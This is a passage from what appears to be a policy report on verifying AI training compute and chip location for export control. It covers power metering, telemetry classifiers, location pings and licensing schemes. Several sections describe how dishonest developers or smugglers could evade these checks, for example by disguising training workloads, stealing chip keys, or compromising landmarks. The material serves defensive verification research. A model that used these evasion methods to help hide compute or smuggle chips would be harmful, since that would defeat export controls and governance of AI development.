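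The simplest check uses the site's total electricity consumption. If a server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts and runs at 40 percent utilisation, performing 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, takes about 8.9 gigawatt-hours. At peak speed it would take about 3.5 gigawatt-hours, and 8-bit arithmetic could at best halve that figure. An H100 site that used one gigawatt-hour in a year therefore did not train a model above the threshold.

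High power consumption proves much less. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification methods, estimates the demand of 10,000 H100s at about 10 megawatts. That many chips could pass the EU's threshold in about a month, but their demand is hard to distinguish from that of other large electricity users. A site that generates its own power may not appear in a utility's records.

### Estimating FLOP from energy

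In 2026 a summer research fellow at the University of Chicago tested whether a FLOP count could be calculated from energy readings. The first experiment used a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with a small NVIDIA GPU and a power limit of 25 watts. It is far too small to train a useful language model, so the fellow wrote a program that imitates training on random tokens. The fellow ran the program in 26 configurations, varying the model's width and depth, the length of the texts and the batch size, and kept the 21 in which the GPU was busy at least 80 percent of the time.

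The estimator used the computer's power readings and the share of time its memory controller was active. The fellow fitted it to 14 configurations, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this with 200 random splits. The average error was 4.5 percent, with almost no bias. However, in 59 percent of the splits, at least one estimate was off by more than 10 percent.

The second experiment used two V100s, data-centre GPUs from before the A100 and H100, connected by NVLink. Each GPU held a full copy of the model, and the two exchanged their weight adjustments after every step. Of 91 configurations, 88 kept both GPUs busy enough, and the fellow ran each of these ten times. The algorithmic count, calculated from the sizes of the matrices, served as the correct answer. The estimator's formula was:

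Trillions of FLOP = (E − a × M − b × N − P × t) / e

| Term | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| E | Energy both GPUs used, minus what they would have used when idle | Power readings twice a second, added up over the run |
| M | Terabytes moved between the GPUs and their memory | Share of time the memory interface was active, times its top speed of 900 GB/s |
| a | Energy per terabyte of memory traffic | Fitted |
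| N | Terabytes moved over NVLink | Traffic counters |
| b | Energy per terabyte of NVLink traffic | Fitted |
| P | Extra power that any job draws, whatever its size | Fitted |
| t | Length of the run | Measured |
| e | Energy per trillion FLOP | Fitted |

The subtractions should leave only the energy spent on arithmetic, and dividing that energy by e gives the number of operations. The fellow fitted the constants to two thirds of the configurations and tested them on the rest, again repeating the process 200 times.

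| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Power, memory activity and NVLink traffic | 15.1% |
| Power and memory activity | 15.1% |
| Power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals | 10.4% |

Subtracting the energy used to move data did not improve the estimate, most likely because the power reading already includes that energy. In similar training jobs on busy GPUs, data traffic also tends to rise with the amount of arithmetic, so a separate traffic reading adds little information. The memory reading is also crude, because the interface can be active without moving data at its top speed. Each extra term lets the formula fit more quirks of the calibration runs, which makes its predictions for new runs worse.

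The neural network had two layers of 32 units. Its inputs were the three signals plus the run's length, average power and several ratios, so its 10.4 percent result does not show that a power meter alone could do as well. The network may have used the traffic readings in a way that a linear formula could not.

The fellow also played the role of a dishonest developer. The most effective disguise raised the median error to about 25 percent, and the worst estimate was 41 percent too low. With an error of that size, a run of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP would appear as 9.4 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold.

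### What two old GPUs can show about a data centre

The V100 experiment shows that energy use can give a rough FLOP count for ordinary training jobs on a machine whose behaviour the verifier already knows. The task was easier than it would be in a data centre because every job used 16-bit arithmetic and had the machine to itself, and the fellow calibrated the estimator on the same two GPUs that it later measured. In a frontier cluster, chips also spend part of their time waiting for each other or recovering from failures.

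The power readings also came from the GPUs' own sensors, through software that a real owner would control. An outside meter would avoid that problem, but it would also count the power used by fans and CPUs and the power lost in conversion.

More data would not necessarily reduce the error, because much of the error seems to depend on the model's shape. Estimates from 10,000 chips running the same job for a month would tend to be wrong in the same direction. The verifier could reduce the error by calibrating on a job very similar to the declared one, but this requires the developer to describe its model truthfully.

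### How much work a power meter can miss

The energy used per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham measured a 25-fold range on NVIDIA's A100, from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for the least demanding 8-bit operations to 19.5 for the most demanding 32-bit ones. The number format contributed a factor of 13.5, the values being multiplied contributed 1.88, and the location of the data contributed 1.04. The researchers could not vary the chip's voltage, which they expect to add a factor of about 1.5.

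They then calculated how much undeclared work could go unnoticed if a verifier knew only the total power and the number format of the declared work. The worst case arises when declared work takes up 42 percent of the chip's 16-bit capacity:

1. The declared work is about 1.31 × 10^14 operations per second. Each of these could honestly take anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, a difference of about 143 watts in total.
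2. The power the chip draws apart from its arithmetic could vary by another 41 watts, so the verifier cannot account for 184 watts.
3. The cheapest undeclared operation costs 0.51 picojoules. At that price, 184 watts pays for about 3.6 × 10^14 operations per second, or 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak.

The result can exceed the chip's 16-bit capacity because 8-bit work runs up to twice as fast. The calculation assumes that all three quantities reach their extremes at the same time, which may be impossible on a real chip. In tests, the researchers matched the energy of an honest run while performing undeclared work equal to 0.41 of capacity. Under the conditions they measured, the limit for an A100 therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16 of capacity.

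Further knowledge narrows the range. Each row in the next table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Undeclared work it cannot rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Total power and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much per operation as the real language-model layers tested | 0.071 |
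| The chip stayed loaded with work throughout | 0.059 |

Even the second row is not yet achievable, because no verifier can observe the clock speed independently. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that, without that observation, repeating the declared work would leave the figure at about 1. An antenna beside the rack might measure the clock speed, since a circuit that switches at a given frequency also radiates at that frequency, but they have not tested one.

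Even 0.059 of peak speed is a lot of computing in a large cluster. If that limit applied to each of 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, the undeclared work could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days. Nobody has yet derived the limit for a whole facility, where the owner can also choose how to spread work among the chips.

These results are compatible with the much smaller errors in the V100 experiment, because the fellow's estimator was fitted to the typical energy use of ordinary 16-bit training, while Kimpson and colleagues let energy use vary as far as the hardware permits. A power-based estimate is useful for finding mistakes in an honest developer's report, but it gives only a loose upper bound if the developer is dishonest, so the verifier also needs to know what kind of work the chip was doing.

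### Telling training from inference

In 2022, Tang and colleagues used data from MIT's Supercloud cluster to show that routine chip readings could identify machine-learning jobs when nobody was trying to hide them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) extended this to disguised jobs. They recorded nine standard readings once a second, including power, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and PCIe traffic. Their data covers 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 inference and 185 other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

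A random forest, a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, classified 30-second stretches of these readings as training or not training with 98.2 percent accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari present this as the result for a cooperative operator, but the 1,396 runs it draws on must include at least 413 of the 421 disguised ones. When they left one GPU model out of the classifier's training data, accuracy on that model was still above 99 percent.

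The classifier's average accuracy was 95.2 percent on disguises it had not seen before. This fell to 92.2 percent when the test disguises included some designed with knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, the hardest of which were detected only 43 to 87 percent of the time. Multi-GPU training was easier to recognise, at 99.6 percent or more, but no test used more than eight GPUs.

Because of false alarms, a regulator would have to combine many readings before acting. The classifier mislabeled other work as training in about 3 percent of cases, so a company serving customers on 10,000 chips could expect about 300 of them to be mislabeled this way at any moment.

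Rahman and Tajdari argue that training is hard to disguise because it takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. This ratio constrains less than it seems to, because a power reading does not show how many tokens the chip processed. They acknowledge that their results also depend on hardware that signs the readings and protects them from the owner.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that dependence by clamping a current sensor around an H200's power cable. The sensor took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded 930 samples of undisguised work, covering 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI work, including an idle GPU. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were not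 in its training data.

Training could be recognised mainly by the optimiser update, when the chip changes the weights at the end of each step. Memory speed limits this stage, so the arithmetic units are less active and the current drops briefly. Most of the useful signal lay below 20 kilohertz, and cutting the number of readings by a factor of 256 hardly affected the result.

Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 samples of training under four disguises. A classifier not trained on the disguise being tested still detected at least 99 percent of the samples for three of them. For the fourth, it detected 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and adding a rule to detect the drop in current raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

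Every training sample in the study contained at least one complete optimiser update, but a five-second recording of a large run may not. Apertus took about 5.7 seconds per step (16.8 million tokens on 4,096 chips), so a verifier would need longer recordings.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A classifier has to learn what training looks like, including disguises that its designers may not have imagined. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead taught a detector only what the declared work looks like, so that anything else triggers an alarm. He recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle.

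The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of five-second stretches of training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test it found all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably.

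The method depends on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the detector raised an alarm during almost all idle time, which made the fault obvious. Another faulty set was more dangerous because the detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. Training in the reference recordings could cause the same silent failure. A verifier therefore has to supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector with known examples of undeclared work. The recordings should also cover several days, since a detector using a reference from one session flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days.

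An alarm means only that the chip's activity did not match its declaration, possibly because of an honest mistake. It would trigger an inquiry, much as an anomaly does in nuclear inspections. A company that serves many models to changing numbers of customers would have a far longer list of declared work than the one in this test.

### Metering a whole facility

Putting a sensor on every chip would be expensive and intrusive, while a meter on the main supply needs much less access. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) examined whether such a meter could detect a large training run. In each training step, the chips draw less power while they exchange results, so the facility's demand rises and falls in a regular cycle. Inference does not produce this cycle because customers' requests keep changing the work.

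The detector divides a five-minute recording into overlapping pieces and measures the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then looks for a strong frequency that persists, allowing for slow changes because the length of a training step drifts as hardware slows down or recovers. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

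The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second, because averaging over a full second would cancel out a one-second cycle. Under the most effective disguise, 73 percent of five-minute recordings showed no sign of training, but the detector still caught 87 percent of the disguised runs within a day. In a test with a small model, the disguise also required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

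All the power data in this study is simulated. Companies keep detailed facility measurements private, so Kimpson and colleagues based the training cycle on published descriptions of data-centre power. They built the model of inference themselves. They assumed between 0.5 and 1.5 training steps per second and searched a slightly wider range. Apertus, at about 0.18 steps per second, would have fallen below that range, although shorter cycles within each step might still have been visible. The verifier could search lower frequencies by analysing longer pieces of the recording.

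Large batches of inference and the GPUs' own power management can produce a similar rhythm. Operators may also install batteries to smooth a data centre's demand for the benefit of the grid, which could remove the rhythm. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips. Even a correct detection doesn't give a FLOP count, so a facility allowed to train small models would need another check on the models' size.

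### Recording what enters and leaves

Network traffic is evidence that does not depend on how much energy arithmetic uses. The most revealing traffic, the exchange of weight adjustments, stays inside the cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a training cluster's external traffic as modest and intermittent, so its volume would be a weak signal at best.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting devices on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world. These would compute hashes of everything that passes, recording the content of the traffic without revealing it. An auditor could later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check whether the data complied with the rules.

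Hashes alone cannot expose information hidden in the timing of messages or in the parts of a message that direct it through the network, so a gateway would standardise these features before the data left. The design uses passive splitters, which divide the light in an optical fibre, so each side can process its own copy of the traffic without having to trust a processor supplied by the other.

The operator would have to store the data for as long as auditors could ask for it. A single connection running constantly at 100 gigabits per second produces about one petabyte a day. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts.

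The hashes do not count operations, but they would make it hard to get an undeclared model out of the cluster over the network, which limits its usefulness to the developer. An operator could still use the model inside the facility or carry it out on a storage device, so inspectors would also have to control physical access.

### What the signals reveal about a developer's secrets

A sensor that can detect training may also pick up information about the model. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which electromagnetic emissions revealed a neural network's design and even its weights. They also cite work in which researchers reconstructed users' text from the pattern of sub-networks that a mixture-of-experts model used.

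Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because the classifier never has access to the model's weights, data or settings. Once-a-second readings contain less detail than a 10-megahertz recording, but they still need protection. Kimpson, Baker and Graham cite studies in which another program on the same machine used power and energy counters to infer a model's architecture and settings.

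Gargiulo and Kulp's sensor recorded far more detail than their classifier needed, so a verifier could limit the exposure by filtering out the higher frequencies before storing anything. The measuring device could also release only its conclusion, as a guarantee processor does. Both sides would have to inspect the device, because one that secretly kept the full recording would be useful for espionage. A meter on the facility's main supply should reveal less about any one model, since it measures the combined demand of many chips and takes only a few readings a second.

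### An open observatory

Nearly all of these studies lack measurements from a large training run whose size and purpose are known. Under a 2026 proposal, publicly funded computing centres would publish such data through an Open Compute Verification Observatory. They would start with readings that GPUs already provide, each labelled with the work the chip was doing, and later add external power sensors, electromagnetic measurements and network taps.

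The model for the observatory is Galmon, a volunteer network that monitors Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. After Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019 with little official explanation, volunteers built a public system in roughly two months that tracks the satellites' clocks and orbits. They could do this because the satellites broadcast their signals to everyone and the EU publishes the format. A data centre's readings, by contrast, become public only if its operator chooses to release them.

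Switzerland would be a good place to start, since its Alps supercomputer has more than 10,000 GH200 chips and was used to train the Apertus model. The model's weights and training data are already open, so publishing power readings would put fewer secrets at risk. Its developers have also published a detailed operation count. If they recorded a future run with an external meter, researchers could test energy-based estimates on thousands of chips and check whether the cycle that Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated is visible in practice.

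By the proposal's own account, the companies that volunteer would be the ones nobody worries about, and a company might join to avoid stricter checks. An archive of honest runs also cannot show how well a method works against deception, and it would help anyone who wanted to practise imitating permitted work. The organisers could reduce that last risk by keeping some recordings private for testing. The observatory would still be worth building as a research project, because verifiers cannot set a sensible alarm threshold until they know what normal work looks like in a large data centre.

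## Verifying where a chip is

Power meters and operation counters measure a chip's activity, but export-control officials mainly need to know its location. A location check can help establish this without revealing anything about the workload.

### How restricted chips reach China

Smuggling usually involves a third country, as Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally. Someone then relabels the chips and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a few GPUs to 10,000.

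The total number of chips diverted to China is uncertain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tracking legislation, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were diverted there in 2024. A Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion of NVIDIA chips reached China in three months, according to Transformer. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, mapped routes that were still active, including purchases by universities and transfers through Southeast Asia.

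Individual cases can be large. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million worth of GPU servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). The article also cites a Reuters report that an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had arranged at least $7.5 billion of shipments to Chinese firms. The allegation is unproven. Megaspeed, which is under criminal investigation in the United States, says it complies with export law, according to the news site Infobae.

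NVIDIA said in October 2026 that the diversion found so far was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has. That may be true of the cases that officials and journalists have uncovered, but it leaves out the ones they have missed. CNAS (2025) recommended software that lets an owner prove that a chip is not in China, partly because it would provide better data. Officials could make a first estimate of the scale of diversion by counting the chips whose owners could no longer prove this, and could identify the exporters and distributors who had handled those chips.

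### From a signed reply to a distance

The leading method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message, or "ping". It needs a set of landmarks, which are trusted servers at known locations. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number and records the time.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark records when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
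4. The landmark halves the round-trip time and multiplies the result by the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled. This gives the greatest possible distance to the chip.

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and 200 in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal had at most 2.5 milliseconds for each direction, so the chip is no more than 750 kilometres away, or 500 kilometres if the signal went through fibre.

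Real connections are slower than this because cables take detours, network equipment holds messages in queues, and the chip needs time to compute the signature. Each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance, so the test might show only that a chip 50 kilometres from the landmark is within 2,000 kilometres. The owner can add more delay but cannot make a chip 2,000 kilometres away appear to be within 50, because the chip cannot sign the random number before receiving it. The landmark does the timing, so the chip doesn't need a trustworthy clock.

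*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an IAPS study by Brass and Aarne, uses measured internet delays to work through an example in which a Japanese company buys a restricted chip and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The table doubles the study's one-way times to give round-trip times and adds the light-speed limit.

| Where the chip is | Round trip to Osaka | Greatest distance, in fibre | Greatest distance, at light speed |
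|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 9.3 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 48.5 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

The study concludes from the fibre speed that the first chip cannot plausibly be in China. The second chip might be in China or in many other places, so its owner needs to explain the result.

The light-speed limit is safer because no radio or laser link can exceed it, but here it would keep an honest owner from passing the check. It shows only that the chip is within 1,400 kilometres of Osaka, and Shanghai is about 1,360 kilometres away. In IAPS's informal trials with real delays, this stricter calculation seemed likely to cause the same problem in more than half of cases. A second landmark in Tokyo would solve it for this chip.

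The farther a chip is from China, the easier it is to show that it is outside the country. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip that responds to a Singapore landmark within 13 milliseconds must be outside mainland China, whatever kind of link it uses. This helps enforcement because several known smuggling routes run through Southeast Asia. It is much harder to show which permitted country a chip is in. Singapore and Kuala Lumpur are only about 300 kilometres apart, so a circle with a 500-kilometre radius around either city contains both. An export licence should therefore require the buyer to prove that a chip is not in a prohibited country, rather than that it is in a particular permitted one.

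### How an owner could cheat

Satellite positioning would be more precise, but GPS signals often fail inside data centres, and one research team built a device for about $200 that fakes them. A chip's internet address is no more reliable, since a virtual private network (VPN) can make a connection appear to come from another country.

Critics quoted in *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argue that owners could also defeat delay measurements with VPNs, proxies or artificial delays. These methods work against systems that estimate a chip's position. In a 2010 experiment that IAPS cites, added delays moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. A simpler test checks only whether a chip is close enough to a landmark, and these methods do not defeat it because a VPN or an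 artificial delay only makes the chip look farther away.

An owner could instead try to shorten the delay by leasing dark fibre, a private cable that avoids the detours and queues of the public internet. IAPS puts the price at roughly $100 to $1,500 per mile per month and treats this as a serious weakness, which it is for methods that convert typical internet delays into distances. But a limit calculated from the speed of light in glass already assumes a perfect, straight fibre, so leasing one doesn't help the owner. A faster radio or laser link could beat that limit, but not a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum.

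Two other attacks can produce a false pass. An attacker who controls a landmark can report a shorter time than it measured, so landmarks should be outside the countries the check is meant to exclude. An attacker who extracts the chip's private key could also have a computer beside the landmark sign the replies while the chip works in China. To prevent this, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying a GPU by the peculiarities of its hardware instead of a stored key. The method recognised individual GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

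Under the export-control requirement set out earlier, faking the replies of 1,000 chips should cost more than smugglers could earn from them. The Action Fund's estimate implies a value of about $36,000 to $50,000 per chip, or $36 million to $50 million for 1,000. Faking the replies might well cost more than the profit on such a consignment if each key has to be extracted in a laboratory, but it will not if a software flaw exposes the keys of every chip of the same model.

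The easiest way for a smuggler to evade a location check is to disconnect the chips from the internet so that they can't respond. Chips may also fail to respond for legitimate reasons. Some data centres are cut off from outside networks for security, and large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. If 2 percent of 100,000 registered chips were switched off during a check, officials would have to find out why 2,000 chips hadn't responded. A registry of who bought each chip and where it should be would make the owners' explanations easier to check.

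### Landmarks and their cost

IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It would need several dozen landmarks at most, concentrated in East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe, where permitted and prohibited countries are close together. IAPS tentatively estimates that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, so three dozen would cost between $270,000 and $810,000 over three years.

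Later estimates are much higher. CSIS puts the number of landmarks at 100 to 500, which at about $25,000 each would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus up to $1 million for a firmware update. Even the highest annual figure is about 4 percent of the value of the servers in the October 2026 smuggling case, so the cost of the landmarks is not a strong argument against the system. The larger expense may be the staff who follow up failed checks. CSIS argues that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls, already has too few people and tools.

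Existing infrastructure could also reduce the cost. A demonstration with H100s used Google Cloud servers as landmarks. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly tracks its TPUs across its data centres by a similar method (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*).

### Inspections and sworn declarations

An exporter can also send someone to look at the chips, or ask the buyer to swear that they are still there.

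| Method | What a pass shows | How a smuggler could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reply with a time limit | A device with this chip's key is within a certain distance | Steal the key or take over a landmark |
| On-site inspection | Equipment that looked right was there that day | Show replicas |
| Video inspection | The same, as far as a camera can show | Stage the scene or generate false video |
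| Sworn declaration | The company accepts legal responsibility for its statement | Lie |

In one US case, prosecutors alleged that the defendants tried to fool inspectors by setting out dummy servers in a warehouse and using hair dryers to remove and reattach labels, according to Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*. Inspection visits also take a lot of labour. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends reserving them for high-risk exports. It describes video inspections as cheaper but easier to manipulate.

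Declarations cost almost nothing to collect, and if someone lies, prosecutors can charge them with making a false statement. Declarations suit a company with assets and a reputation in the United States, but they are weak against a shell company that plans to disappear, particularly since smugglers already use false paperwork.

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared the options in a September 2026 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They judged pings and physical inspections to be the two best methods, and pings to be the more cost-effective. They concluded that the most effective system would probably combine pings with a small number of inspections.

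Combining inspections with pings makes sense because the two methods fail in different ways. Inspectors can find a chip that is switched off in a storeroom and cannot answer a ping. A replica might fool them, but a ping can expose it because an empty server cannot sign a random number. Inspectors could run the same test on site by requesting signed replies from a sample of the servers. They could also use ping results to decide which sites to visit first.

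### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, announced in December 2025, estimates a chip's position from the delay in communicating with servers that NVIDIA runs, according to TRT World. At the time, NVIDIA planned to support its Blackwell chips first and was looking at ways to include older generations. HWSW's *Nehezíti az Nvidia a chipcsempészek dolgát* adds that the part installed on the customer's machine is open-source and can only read data.

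The software checks firmware and collects data on power use, temperature, hardware status, system configuration and network delay, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, which relays a report in The Register. Customers can see the results for their own GPUs on a dashboard. NVIDIA and the Commerce Department can also see results, and the department's officials can compare the location with the one on the export licence.

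On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA made the tool compulsory for some foreign cloud providers and said it would also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there, CBS News reported. Together, these measures are roughly what CSET had recommended two months earlier. NVIDIA counts more than 100,000 monitored GPUs, which is a large number for a governance feature but of the same order of magnitude as the estimated number of chips diverted to China in 2024 alone.

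Whether the result can be trusted depends on who measures the delay. If NVIDIA's server times a reply signed by the GPU, the owner cannot make the chip look closer than it is. If the program on the owner's machine does the timing, a dishonest owner could falsify the delay as easily as a counter reading. An auditor from the Commerce Department should first ask who does the timing.

### The Chip Security Act

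The Chip Security Act, a proposed US law, would make such checks mandatory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan House group followed on 15 May (Mulligan, 2025, *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). The original bill required location verification on exported high-performance AI chips within 180 days. It also required the Commerce and Defense Departments to study other features, such as protection against tampering, and allowed them to make these features mandatory within two years. Exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion.

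The House Rules Committee's July draft of the bill, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), is more flexible and accepts several alternatives to pings. An exporter could rely on periodic audits at the buyer's site, or on certificates from a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous and secure control of the chips. The Commerce Department could also approve other methods.

On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says the indictment gave the effort new urgency.

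The committee's version of the bill was less strict than the original. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* reports that it did not require companies to add tracking technology or a remote shut-off. Existing security practices could count as compliance, and the Commerce Secretary could waive some rules to protect US competitiveness. The Secretary would have a year to write rules on reporting unauthorised movements of chips and changes of user.

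Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate's version contained it by 11 November, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it in the final package. The attached bill was therefore close to becoming law in early December 2026. Congress had yet to pass the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

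According to Eastland, the final measure requires either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. If the Commerce Department accepts a company's own inventory, a seller could comply without pinging any chips to check their location. The Act's effect on smuggling will therefore depend heavily on the department's rules.

### Sponsors and the semiconductor industry

The sponsors said from the start that the technology already existed. Bill Huizenga, who leads the bill in the House, describes it as a way to spread the best security practices. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needs to be confident that exported chips will not reach the Chinese military. The Action Fund calls location verification a proven technology that needs no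 new hardware.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, disagreed. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in a letter that called the tracking requirements burdensome and asked for a full review of their technical feasibility before Congress legislated. In March 2026 it described the requirements as new, untested and potentially unfeasible.

Critics objected that major changes to a chip take two to three years, while the original bill allowed 180 days. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that a firmware update would be enough, without new silicon, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. One IAPS estimate is that deployment could take as little as six months. Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could comply, but they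 never put this in writing and NVIDIA has not confirmed it.

Since NVIDIA's announcement of 30 November, it has been hard to argue that location checks are infeasible for its newest chips. But the checks are still untested against smugglers, since the customers who volunteered for Fleet Intelligence had little reason to cheat, so the Action Fund is premature in calling the technology proven. The Commerce Department could resolve much of this uncertainty by paying independent teams to attack the system and publishing how often they succeeded.

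The industry also worries that foreign customers will turn to suppliers whose chips do not report their location to anyone in the United States. That risk depends partly on whether buyers believe the software can only report a location, and it would grow if the same system could also disable a chip.

Location checks do not stop Chinese companies from renting chips abroad. A GPU in Malaysia can pass every location check while a customer in China uses it to train a model. The Commerce Department addressed such rentals on 17 November 2026, when it said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would give the department authority over the rentals themselves. To enforce rules on rentals, officials would need to know who is using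 a chip and for how much computation, and location checks do not provide that information.

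## Limiting use through licences and hardware allowances

A chip that fails a location check keeps working, but if it also needed a new licence every few weeks, an export-control office could make the chip useless by declining to renew the licence. Two think tanks described this idea, called offline licensing, in 2024. CNAS (2024) proposed that the manufacturer or a regulator could decline to renew the key for the chip's security module if the owner had acquired the chip in breach of an export agreement, or if the user refused a legally required check. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND examined a similar scheme in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* while looking for features that would let companies export chips that US rules otherwise restrict.

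The licence is a signed file, so an owner can obtain it on any computer and carry it to a chip that has no internet connection.

### How a licence runs down

In the RAND scheme, as Ansari describes it, a GPU whose licence has expired falls back to 1 percent of its computing performance. A smuggler with a few hundred of these chips would have almost no computing power to sell. But an owner of 100,000 H100s would still have the equivalent of 1,000, enough to perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, in about 290 days.

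Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a stricter version that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence names one chip and grants it a number of clock cycles. After secure boot, the chip does the following:

1. It looks in its memory for a licence and checks the regulator's signature, the chip's ID and whether the allowance is plausible. The licence number must also be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
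2. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. If one passes, the chip permanently records the licence number, so that nobody can use it twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

Petrie's example licence grants 10^15 clock cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly an H100's speed, that lasts just under seven days. An idle chip uses up its allowance as fast as a busy one, so the licence limits running time rather than operations. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and because he only wanted to switch chips on or off. A regulator could still calculate the maximum computation a licence allows. At its 16-bit peak, an H100 could perform about 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP on one licence, so a run of 10^25 FLOP would need at least 17,000 licences.

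Licensing could also enforce rules that the chip itself cannot check. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing each licence only if auditors have received evidence that the chips' recent work complied with the rules.

If a chip records used licences in ordinary flash memory, its owner could restore an earlier copy of that memory and use the same licence again. One-time fuses are safer, but Petrie thought a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used up one fuse and 100 were free, licences would each have to last at least 18 days to cover five years. When a chip loses power, the unused part of its licence is lost, so longer licences waste more. A chip without secure memory could instead send the regulator a random number and accept only a licence that matched it.

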